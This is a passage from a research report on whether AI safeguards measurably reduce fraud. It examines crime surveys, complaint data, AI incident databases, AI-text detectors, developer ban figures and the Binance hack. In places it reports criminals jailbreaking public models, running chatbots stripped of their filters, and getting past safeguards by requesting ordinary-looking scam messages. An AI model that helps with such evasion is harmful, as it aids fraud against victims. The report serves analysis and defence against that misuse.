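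More recently, reports grew faster than the survey's estimate. In the year to June 2026, the estimate rose by 11% to 4.5 million incidents, while direct reports from the public rose by 15%. The Office for National Statistics attributes some of the increase in reports to the City of London Police replacing Action Fraud with a new system, Report Fraud, on December 4, 2025. Reports passed on by the banking trade body UK Finance rose by 79%, mainly because it got more of its members involved.

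The crime survey is still poorly suited to testing a chatbot's safeguards. In the year to March 2025, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents. Bank and credit account fraud, which made up most of the latest increase, usually involves someone misusing card or account details, and 90% of those victims had no contact with the offender. A safeguard that disrupted long romance scams would hardly change the headline count. Only 1% of incidents with a loss cost £10,000 or more, so even a big fall in such cases could be within the survey's sampling error. The survey also excludes businesses, so it misses business email compromise.

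Survey estimates also lag behind current crime. Interviews for the year to June 2026 covered crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, because each person was asked about the previous 12 months. If a developer introduced a safeguard in January 2026, most of the crimes in the estimate from those interviews would have happened before then.

### Why stopping small frauds barely shows

Because victims report large losses more often, the average reporting rate changes with the mix of frauds, even if nobody becomes more or less willing to report. For the same reason, a safeguard that stops large-loss frauds reduces complaints much more than one that stops the same number of small-loss frauds.

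In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scams, losses roughly follow the pattern that Gallup found: a quarter are under $125, half are from $125 to $1,999 and a quarter are $2,000 or more. The assumed average losses in those groups are $60, $600 and $21,000, which gives an overall mean close to Gallup's. At Gallup's reporting rates, federal agencies would receive reports of about 1,125 of these scams. A safeguard might then halve the number of scams in one group without changing the others.

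| Group halved | Change in scams | Change in reports | Change in reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $125 | −12.5% | −3.3% | −0.02% |
| $125 to $1,999 | −25% | −24% | −1.5% |
| $2,000 or more | −12.5% | −22% | −48% |

Halving the number of the smallest scams spares as many people as halving the number of the largest, but it reduces total reported losses by only 0.02%. Much of the difference arises because small scams take little money, and low reporting further reduces their contribution to the total.

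The FTC's own data show the same thing without any assumptions about reporting rates. In 2024, 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the dollars. If a safeguard had prevented every fraud below $10,000, the number of people reporting a loss would have fallen by 87%, but the total dollars reported lost would have fallen by only about 7%. Reported losses grew by about 27% the following year, which would have more than offset that drop.

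Cheap text generation seems well suited to scams that seek small sums from huge numbers of people, and a refusal or an account ban might do the most good against them. Small losses can also hurt. Among households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% of those hit by a scam told Gallup that it had caused severe or moderate financial hardship. An evaluation based on dollars lost would give those households almost no weight.

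### What moves the reporting rate

Changing a complaint form can shift fraud figures even when the amount of fraud stays the same. Grosz and Raval (2025), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared complaints just before and just after the FTC redesigned its fraud-reporting website in 2020, a period too short for actual fraud to change much. Completed online complaints rose by 28%, mostly because people finished forms they would previously have abandoned, not because more people visited the site. The FTC says reporting rose most among older adults, who also tend to report larger losses, so the redesign may have changed the mix of complaints as well as their number.

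Publicity could have a similar effect, because lack of information keeps many victims from reporting. Gallup found that 65% of adults would not know where to report a $5,000 scam. Among victims who reported to nobody, 58% said that being unsure where to go was a factor, and 64% thought that reporting would not help stop future scams. A national campaign about AI scams could address both problems, probably while developers were also tightening their safeguards.

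Money is a stronger motive. Three-quarters of the victims who stayed silent didn't think reporting would get their money back. People do go to whoever might refund them. In the survey that Bera analysed, about 77% told their bank or the company involved, and 8% told the police. Refund rules could therefore raise or lower police figures. Reports would rise if banks had to see a police report before paying a refund, but victims would have less reason to contact the police if banks paid without one. In England and Wales, victims got all their money back in 85% of bank and credit account frauds that caused a loss, but in only 48% of consumer and retail frauds, so a change in refund policy would also affect some types of fraud more than others.

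Complaint rates vary widely by type of fraud. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to government or the Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1% of victims of fraudulent weight-loss products. Rates also vary by location, and Raval found that they were much lower in areas with large minority populations. If a safeguard pushed scammers from one kind of fraud or target to another, complaints could fall sharply while the number of victims stayed the same.

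The effect of shame on reporting is harder to measure. Victims in England and Wales described shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of fraud incidents. In Bera's data, 14% of those who reported to an institution said it had made them feel blamed, as did 23% of those in households with incomes under $50,000. AI may weaken this barrier, because victims may find it easier to report being fooled by a convincing cloned voice than by a clumsy email. If so, the reporting rate for AI-assisted fraud would rise as the public learned how good the fakes had become, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

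Changes in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole long-term rise in fraud. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* quotes an FTC official's testimony that reported losses have grown by nearly 430% since 2020. Among adults aged 60 and over, reports of losses above $100,000 rose by 351% from 2020 to 2024, while reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39%. An easier form or a publicity campaign would probably have brought in many more small reports too. But a change in reporting far too small to explain the long-term rise could easily hide a 5% or 10% fall in fraud, and a safeguard's effect may be no larger than that.

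## What can AI incident databases show?

AI incident databases collect published accounts, mostly news stories, of harm involving AI. They don't depend on victims filing a complaint, and they can show how a fraud worked in more detail than police statistics do. But journalists cover very few frauds, so the number of entries doesn't show how common AI-assisted fraud is or whether safeguards have reduced it.

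### How the databases choose what to include

Volunteers supply most of the AI Incident Database (AIID). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, though some search for them. Human editors then decide which submissions qualify.

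*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". It tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This test excludes some AI-assisted fraud, such as a scam in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar. Editors record public allegations and don't rule on whether they are true.

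The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards identified each day, around 10 and 30.

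The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is also curated by hand. Its entries often give only the month or year of an incident.

The three databases differ greatly in coverage. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so the smaller databases may hold more of these incidents than the counts show.

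### From news story to database entry

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a woman sent $9,000 to scammers after a call in what sounded like her grandson's voice. A reader submits the story to the AIID, and an editor finds no existing entry for it. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the new entry would look roughly like this:

| Information | What the entry would contain |
|---|---|
| What happened | A cautious title and a description of about 500 characters |
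| Date | The date of the call, if the newspaper gave it |
| Deployer (who used the AI) | Scammers |
| Harmed party | The woman, probably described by a general class |
| AI system | A general class such as voice cloning, unless the story names a product |
| Developer | Nothing specific, unless someone identified the product |
| Loss | No separate field, though the description may mention the $9,000 |
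| Safeguards on the AI system | No separate field |
| Similar cases that nobody reported | No separate field |

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tools used to make the scams.

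Incident databases often don't identify who provided or deployed the AI, especially in cases of deliberate misuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They classed 3,828 incidents as malicious use and found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 of them (45%). Knowing which model was used would still not show whether its safeguards had failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find a cause.

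The AIID's rules also exclude most cases in which a safeguard works. Editors can record a near harm if a bank employee stops the woman as she is about to pay, because the employee is independent of the AI system, but they usually record nothing when a safeguard built into the system prevents the harm. So the database has no entry when a voice-cloning service refuses to copy the grandson's voice, and it also has none when a fraud succeeds but no journalist hears about it.

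### One fraud, several entries or none

The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days after registering it. If police arrest the people behind a scam six weeks later, the new stories may create a second event, and a trial may create a third. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and can merge duplicates, but the OECD warns that later articles are still likely to become separate events.

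Duplicates can badly distort a trend. In a search for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Two additional cases and much more coverage had raised the number of entries almost tenfold.

AIID editors avoid much double counting by attaching later articles to the original incident. But the October 2026 version of their guide lets them keep an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for separate events within it, so one scam network could still account for several entries.

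Most frauds produce no entry in an AI incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a case must pass: someone detects the harm, recognises AI's role, makes a record and passes it to someone who reports it, and then the report reaches the database and falls within its scope. If half the cases that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% would get an entry. Cases that are dramatic, new and in English are more likely to get through, so a deepfake video call with a fake executive is more likely to be recorded than a text message written by a chatbot.

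### Why the numbers have grown

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the AIID held over 750 incidents in 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026. Some of the added incidents may be older, but yearly figures also rose. According to Booth, reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos have featured in more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

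Press interest explains part of the growth, as Atherton accepts. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because reports of AI misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025 while the total rose. If journalists had become more interested in all AI stories, those categories should have risen too. But journalists may also have moved from one AI topic to another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that, of the 14 themes it tracks, some receive a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking share.

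Declining press interest can also hide growth in incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this effect now far outweighs that of the extra attention AI receives. If so, deepfake scams could be rising even if the number recorded stays flat.

Collection methods have also changed. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which included scoring whether the first five sentences of an article were positive or negative. Until the reclassification is complete, a trend spanning November 2024 may partly reflect the switch. The AIID has a similar problem because it relies on a small group of contributors, and a few people setting up keyword alerts could noticeably raise its total.

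Greater use of AI can increase total harm even when each use becomes safer. Mengesha and colleagues show this with US self-driving vehicles, whose recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven grew faster, from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Calculating a similar rate for fraud would require the number of attempts, which nobody knows.

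In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake", and use by the number of users who had starred eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. After adjusting for both, they found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This is some evidence that press attention was not the only cause. However, GitHub stars don't cover commercial tools or show how often people use a tool, let alone how often they use it for crime.

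The same team tested whether AIID counts follow real events by comparing the database's self-driving car incidents with the collisions that California requires companies testing these cars to report. Across 85 months, the correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. California recorded a collision in every month, but the AIID had no incident in 54% of them.

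Part of the mismatch arises because the AIID cases included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California. Fraud counts could still be less reliable than crash counts, because a crash on a public road is harder to hide than a payment to a scammer.

### Fraud entries and police complaints

Mengesha and colleagues also used a language model to search the AIID for Americans who had lost money to investment scams involving deepfakes. They compared the results with FBI complaints about investment fraud.

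| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 13 | 21 |
| Victims described in those entries | 13 to 1,101 | 23 to 970,166 |
| FBI investment fraud complaints | about 48,000 | about 73,000 |
| Of which mention AI | Not counted | 4,356 |

In 2025 the FBI received about 207 investment fraud complaints mentioning AI for each matching AIID entry. The FBI's tag includes any mention of AI, and an AIID entry can cover many victims, so this ratio doesn't show what share of cases the database captured. Still, the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found across three databases and more than ten years equal only 40% of the 22,364 AI-tagged complaints that the FBI received in 2025.

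The range for the number of victims in 2025 is also far too wide to show a trend. The upper end is probably so high because a few entries describe whole campaigns or repeat claims about the number of people affected. Counting entries instead of victims avoids this problem, but it gives a campaign with thousands of victims the same weight as one phone call.

### What the databases do well

These weaknesses matter less to someone who wants to know what kinds of fraud are possible. The AIID lists deepfake incidents going back to March 2017, while the FBI's first AI count covers 2025. An investigator or bank that reads the entries can learn about a new method years before official statistics include it.

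The attached reports can also show how a fraud happened. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AIID to verify named cases, such as the deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, but not to measure volume, because editors decide which incidents it includes.

Reading entries can reveal patterns that counting them misses. From the self-driving reports, Abraham and colleagues identified Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and the company's withdrawal after a crash in 2023, and they matched these events to the period of greatest risk in the official collision data. They already knew the industry well, which fits their argument that experts should interpret the entries instead of relying on a formula.

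Databases can also set a lower bound on harm. If the allegations are true and researchers have removed duplicates, at least 23 Americans lost money to deepfake investment scams in 2025. That proves the scams exist, but the bound is very weak when there are thousands of complaints. The bound can rise while harm falls if journalists cover a larger share of cases.

Readers can easily mistake evidence from incident databases for a measurement. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said deepfake fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a "study".

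### Why they can't measure a safeguard's effect

It is difficult to test a safeguard by comparing the number of entries before and after a developer introduced it, partly because databases often list incidents under dates months after the harm began. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter it was more than 485 days. Many frauds listed after the safeguard's introduction would therefore have started before it.

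Abraham and colleagues compared deepfake incidents before and after several policies. Their adjusted measure of risk fell sharply after TikTok introduced a deepfake policy in August 2020, but not after later government measures. They conclude that controls on platforms can work. But the AIID contained very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so a few stories could have caused the fall. TikTok's policy also governed what people could post, not what an AI model would generate.

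Their classification of deepfakes since March 2022 depends heavily on interpretation. Under their six-phase rules, deepfakes would count as "Endemic Mitigated", meaning that controls are visibly containing the harm. They chose "Endemic Unmitigated" instead because nobody had shown that any outside intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the label is not evidence that safeguards have failed.

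Mengesha and colleagues' framework addresses the lack of a rate by comparing the estimated change in harm with the estimated change in exposure, meaning opportunities for harm. When exposure grows faster than harm, harm per exposure falls. The researchers class such a problem as "mitigating" and take this as a sign that safeguards are working. They suspect that deepfake investment scams fit this pattern, but they class them as "unclassifiable" because their evidence on attempts comes largely from security companies' figures on other kinds of deepfake attack.

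Harm per attempt is the wrong measure for many AI safeguards, so better data on attempts would not be enough. Suppose scammers make a million deepfake approaches a year and 1,000 people lose money. If a safeguard stops a random half of the approaches, the number of victims falls to 500, but harm per approach is still one in a thousand. Under the framework's basic rules, steady harm per exposure with falling exposure counts as "concentrating", a category meant for harm that is getting worse for the people still exposed.

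## Can a fraud be traced to a particular AI model?

A developer can claim credit for preventing a fraud only if the offender would otherwise have used its model and the fraud would have depended on it. Complaints and news stories rarely contain enough information to show either. Attribution, or linking a fraud to AI, requires establishing whether the offender used AI, which model they used, and whether the fraud would have succeeded without it.

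The answers relate, in order, to three terms in the formula for the loss prevented: a (the AI-assisted share of losses), m (the share of that loss involving safeguarded models) and s (the share of the blocked loss that happens anyway).

Tracing a fraud to a particular AI model doesn't show whether the fraud would have succeeded without it. Suppose a scammer tricks an accountant into paying a fake invoice, and detectives find the email's text in a ChatGPT history on the scammer's laptop. They now know which company's chatbot helped, but not whether the accountant would have paid after reading a clumsier email.

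### Who holds the evidence

| | Did the offender use AI? | Which model? | Would the fraud have worked without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Has the messages or recordings, and perhaps a suspicion | Almost never knows | Can say what was persuasive, but not what else would have been |
| Bank | Has payment records, which look the same either way | Rarely has any sign | Knows when and how the victim paid |
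| Police | May have seized devices or a confession | May find accounts and software on those devices | Can question offenders and look at their earlier frauds |
| Messaging or social media platform | Sees the volume, timing and sometimes the wording of messages | Rarely has any sign | May know how many targets replied |
| AI developer | Sees requests and answers on its own models | Knows, for its own models only | Knows what help the offender got, but seldom what the victim did |

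To trace a fraud to a model, an investigator has to combine several of these records. Suppose a man loses $30,000 to a romance scam and keeps the chat. Police ask the messaging company who ran the scammer's account, find a suspect and seize a phone with a chatbot app on it. The chatbot's developer then searches the suspect's history for the messages the victim received. A match would show almost beyond doubt which model wrote them.

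Investigators are unlikely to trace many frauds to a particular AI model. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual review of cybercrime, describes how encrypted messaging and national borders leave gaps in investigations. Companies also often delete data before investigators ask for it. If the scammer ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no log for investigators to search.

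Finding the chatbot a scammer used may not reveal whose model it runs on, either. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes criminal marketplaces that sell chatbots for grooming victims alongside phishing kits and fake trading platforms. According to Europol, some criminal chatbots are adapted from legitimate commercial ones and lack their filters.

Investigators might not learn much from a matching log alone. Ezell and colleagues list other things they may need when investigating AI agents, including the model's standing instructions, the software around it and the tools it could use. When a scammer builds a service on a developer's model, as the dating-app studio did with Claude, some of that evidence is on the scammer's computers.

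Mai and colleagues, who developed their fraud tests with law-enforcement experts, found that incident reports rarely show which model an offender used or how existing defences performed.

### What police agencies have established

Europol reports that criminals use AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, generate scripts for call-centre staff, and run voice chatbots that screen potential victims before a human takes over. Its assessment draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025, so it is good evidence that criminals do these things but poor evidence of how often they do them. Europol calls its data primarily qualitative, and its chapter on fraud gives no figures for the number of AI-assisted cases or the money lost in them.

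The same chapter is far more precise about hardware. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian network that rented out phone numbers to criminals. It had at least 1,200 devices running 40,000 SIM cards, and customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Police can seize and count SIM cards, but a chatbot subscription leaves no comparable physical evidence.

The chapter has only one sentence on which models fraudsters use, and it cites "industry intelligence" for the finding that criminals frequently rely on public models they have jailbroken. If this is right, many fraudsters still use mainstream systems and get round the safeguards, which would make m high and b, the share of help that safeguards block, low. But Europol doesn't name the companies behind the intelligence, and "public" could mean either a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model, which have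 very different implications for a developer that controls access to its model.

Police do establish the use of AI when the offence depends on it. A Danish-led investigation into a subscription service for AI-generated child abuse images, where the images themselves were the crime, identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests in 2025. In a fraud case, however, a prosecutor has to prove deception, and the offender is just as guilty whether a person or a chatbot wrote the lie. Detectives therefore have little reason to find out which it was, as Singapore's government has acknowledged about deepfakes.

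INTERPOL makes stronger claims than Europol, but companies make the strongest ones. INTERPOL's assessment says that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes by themselves, and cites Anthropic's August 2025 threat report as an example. The steps it lists include breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom, which are closer to hacking and extortion than to most of the frauds in official statistics. INTERPOL also doesn't estimate how many frauds agents have carried out, only describing what they can do. An analyst who cited both INTERPOL and Anthropic for this claim would be counting the same evidence twice.

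INTERPOL's most publicised figure is that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. INTERPOL calls this an estimate in the assessment but stated it as fact in a press release (INTERPOL, 2026). The assessment's footnote leads to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* gives the underlying figures, which are $3.2 million per operation for scams with blockchain links to AI vendors and $719,000 for scams without them.

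These figures are for revenue, not profit, and they don't show that AI caused the difference. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis worked from known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Gangs with money to spend on tools may simply be bigger. Suppose that large gangs take $4 million per operation and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If large gangs ran 77% of the operations with an AI link and 6% of the others, the averages would be about $3.2 million and $710,000, which is nearly the whole gap without any effect from AI.

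The comparison group probably also includes many AI users. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays by card, has no blockchain link to an AI vendor. The scam compounds whose workers used ChatGPT every day would count as non-AI unless someone there had also bought an AI tool with traceable cryptocurrency. Misclassifying AI users this way could hide a real benefit of AI to scammers, while the difference in size could make AI look beneficial when it isn't. Nobody can tell from the two averages which effect is larger.

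OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, made the claim larger again by linking AI tools in impersonation scams to $14 billion of losses. Chainalysis's headline estimate for all crypto scams and fraud in 2025 was $17 billion. If both figures were right, all other crypto fraud would have taken only $3 billion, which is hard to believe.

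### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft relied on deceiving employees, though it was a hack rather than an ordinary consumer fraud. People blamed AI almost at once. On October 30, before Binance had published any findings, Sinkewicz reported one expert's warning in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, saying AI "is just making hacking so much easier now".

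Binance published a more complicated account on November 3. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes how the hack began in June, when an employee on Binance's crypto wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallet.

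They next approached another engineer through a job-hunting site, posing as a recruiter. The fake employer interviewed the engineer by text and set an assignment containing malicious code. The code gave them control of the engineer's computer in September.

The hackers first used AI in the attack on October 20, when they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this was the only new thing about the attack. He said that none of the other steps required a model. Those steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

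The victim had the best evidence that AI was involved in this case, because the hackers used the victim's own AI tool. It is harder to tell whether they needed the tool for the theft. Segal's list suggests they didn't, since they already controlled one engineer's computer and had conventional methods for the other steps. But that doesn't prove they could have reached the two engineers without the tool, which may have been merely convenient or the only way available in time. The facts published so far support Segal more than Zhao, but they don't settle the question.

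The headline on Landymore's article goes further than the evidence by attributing the hack to employees' use of AI to write code. An employee's wish for an AI tool did help the hackers find their targets, but a malicious advertisement for almost any software that engineers like could have worked too.

A developer's safeguards might have made little difference even if the AI step was essential. The hackers were using a tool meant for employees on a real employee's computer inside the company, so their requests could have looked like normal work. Limits on what the tool could access would probably have been more useful, and setting those was up to Binance.

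The case also shows how a loose label could distort the statistics. A complaint to the FBI about the whole $6.3 billion would get the AI tag just by mentioning AI, and it would add seven times as much as all the AI-tagged losses of 2025. Readers of the annual total would see a huge rise in AI crime caused by one theft in which AI may not have been decisive.

Investigators sometimes infer AI use from how good an attack is. After two crypto hacks in April 2026 that took almost $600 million, the Miami Herald reported that the tracing company TRM Labs thought it highly likely that the hackers had used AI, because they had become much more sophisticated. This could well be true, but better hackers, more time or purchased tools could also explain the improvement. The inference also misses offenders who don't get noticeably better, such as a scammer who uses a chatbot to save an hour a day.

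### Comparing AI with what the offender would otherwise do

Nobody can rerun a real fraud without the AI. Researchers can run the comparison on volunteers, though, and two phishing experiments do so.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested four kinds of email on 101 people. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, fully AI-written emails also got 54%, and AI-written emails with some human help got 56%. If a safeguard had led a scammer to use an expert's email instead of a fully AI-written one, it would have prevented no clicks in this test. But if the four groups were of equal size, each had only about 25 people, so the test could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI.

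*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* had 7,700 participants. Its software searched the web for information about each person and used it to write them an email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a human or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than from having a model write the email.

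Together the experiments suggest that whether a fraud needed AI depends on who committed it. A skilled criminal can research a target and write a good email without a chatbot, but it takes time. A less skilled criminal, or one with a million addresses, would probably have sent something generic without AI. AI could triple the clicks for this second kind of criminal, and the study found that personalising each message cost very little. A detective with only one phishing email usually can't tell which kind of criminal sent it. Clicks are also several steps away from a payment.

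### Detecting AI-written scam emails

Another approach is to look for signs of AI in the messages themselves. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago did this with the email security company Barracuda. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports on their analysis of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The team estimated that by the end of that period, AI models were writing at least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages.

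No one had labelled the emails as human or AI, so the team needed another way to check its detectors. It assumed that people had written every email sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Under that assumption, the share of those emails that a detector flagged as AI-written is its false-positive rate.

The logic of the correction is simple. Let f be the share of recent emails that the detector flags, e the false-positive rate, t the share of AI-written emails that it catches, and p the true share written by AI. Then

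f = p × t + (1 − p) × e, so p = (f − e) ÷ (t − e)

The old emails show e, the share of human-written emails the detector wrongly flags, but not t, the share of AI-written emails it catches. Since t can't exceed 100%, the smallest possible value of p, the share of recent emails written by AI, is (f − e) ÷ (1 − e), where f is the share of recent emails flagged. With invented numbers, if a detector flags 2% of old emails and 52% of recent ones, AI wrote at least 51% of the recent ones. If the detector catches only 80% of AI-written emails, the true share is 64%. Such estimates are therefore best read as minimums.

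These estimates are minimums only if the false-positive rate, e, stays constant. It might not, because people's writing changes, perhaps partly because they read so much AI text, and spammers change what they sell. If the rate in the example had risen to 10% by 2025, the minimum would fall from 51% to 47%. The same rise would affect the smaller estimate much more. If a detector flagged 16% of business email compromise, the minimum would be about 14% at the old rate but less than 7% at 10%.

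Other detectors produce very different estimates. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports a figure from VIPRE, another security company with different customers and methods. VIPRE thought AI had written the entire message in only some of those cases, so its 40% appears to include emails that AI had partly written. The Columbia team found that attackers often use models to polish emails, and a polished email doesn't clearly count as either human-written or AI-written.

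Readers often confuse spam with fraud, but spam includes plenty of advertising that is merely annoying. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, applies the 51% figure only to spam. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), another machine-written entry in the incident monitor, extends it to "all spam and malicious emails", although the share for business email compromise was about a quarter as high. The estimate dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, but Barracuda (2026) notes that MIT Technology Review was still citing it.

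A detector that can estimate how many emails in a large set were written by AI may not reliably show whether AI wrote a particular one. If AI wrote 140 of 1,000 fraudulent emails, a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would flag 126 AI-written emails and 43 human-written ones. About a quarter of the flagged emails would be false positives. A researcher can correct a total for that error, but a court or an insurer looking at a single flagged email can't tell whether it is one of the false positives.

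Identifying the model is even harder. These detectors only separate AI text from human text. To identify the model, a detector would need samples from every model a scammer might use, including new versions and altered open-weight ones. Scam messages are also short, which leaves little text to analyze, and scammers edit the text, translate it or pass it through a second model.

Even a perfect detector couldn't measure losses, because the messages criminals send don't show who paid. The Columbia team found attackers using models to produce many versions of the same email. If each version is counted as a separate email, one campaign counts many times, however much money it made. AI's share of the messages could therefore be far above or below its share of the losses.

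### What AI developers know

Developers have the scammer's requests, which detectors lack. They can also see which model answered and whether it refused, so their reports are among the few public sources that tie a fraud to a named model. In the Cambodian case, WhatsApp supplied the tip and OpenAI had the accounts. Neither company could have worked out the full scheme as easily alone.

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 describe quite different things:

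| Disclosure | Main figures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million accounts, for breaches of any rule | How many people held the accounts, and how many of those people committed fraud |
| Anthropic's dating-app case | More than 20 apps and 4,700 AI personas; at least 25,000 people reached in two weeks | How much less those people would have paid without Claude |
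| OpenAI's Cambodian scam network | Hundreds of targets; some individual losses in the thousands of dollars, unverified | The network's total takings, before and after the ban |

These records are weakest on losses. A developer learns about a payment only if the scammer mentions it, for instance by asking the chatbot to translate a message about a transfer, and the scammer may be exaggerating to impress a boss. Most victims who pay will do so through a bank or crypto exchange that the developer knows nothing about.

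Ban totals have a different problem. They can rise because abuse has grown or because the developer is detecting more of it. Leaving aside mistaken bans, the number of bans is the number of abusive accounts multiplied by the share that the developer detects. Suppose a developer has 100,000 abusive accounts and catches 20% of them, for 20,000 bans. Six months later it has 80,000 abusive accounts and catches 40%, for 32,000 bans. Bans have risen by 60% even though there are 20% fewer abusive accounts.

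Faster detection can also produce more bans from the same people. An offender whom the company catches after six months uses one account in that time, while one whom it catches every week, and who keeps coming back, uses about 26. The extra bans are a sign of progress because the second offender has a harder time, but a reader who took each ban for a new criminal would think that crime had soared. Accounts are also plentiful. The Latvian SIM cards made 49 million possible, more than four times the number Anthropic banned in half a year, though Europol doesn't say whether any of them were with AI companies.

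A wider definition of abuse has the same effect on the total. If Anthropic barred customers in another country, its total bans could jump even if it banned no additional scammers. The total also depends on how many customers a company has. If its customers double and its bans rise by half, it is banning a smaller share of them than before.

A fall in bans is just as hard to interpret, because scammers may have given up or may have learned to disguise their activity. Ban counts also leave out any losses that a model helps people avoid, such as when someone asks a chatbot whether a message is a scam and then doesn't pay.

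Misuse that a developer fails to detect never appears in its figures. Developers are especially likely to miss fraud, because a scammer polishing a message looks much like an honest customer.

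## Do safeguards deny criminals useful help?

A developer can count its refusals, but a refusal protects nobody if the offender gets equally useful help by asking again. The loss prevented depends on b, the share of the loss involving safeguarded models in which the safeguard actually denies the offender the help. Researchers have tried to learn about b by posing as criminals, reading what criminals write to one another and trying AI-run scams on volunteers. Their results suggest that safeguards deny quite a lot of help to beginners who ask openly for criminal material, but very little to organised scammers who want help with ordinary-looking messages.

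### The AI Security Institute's fraud tests

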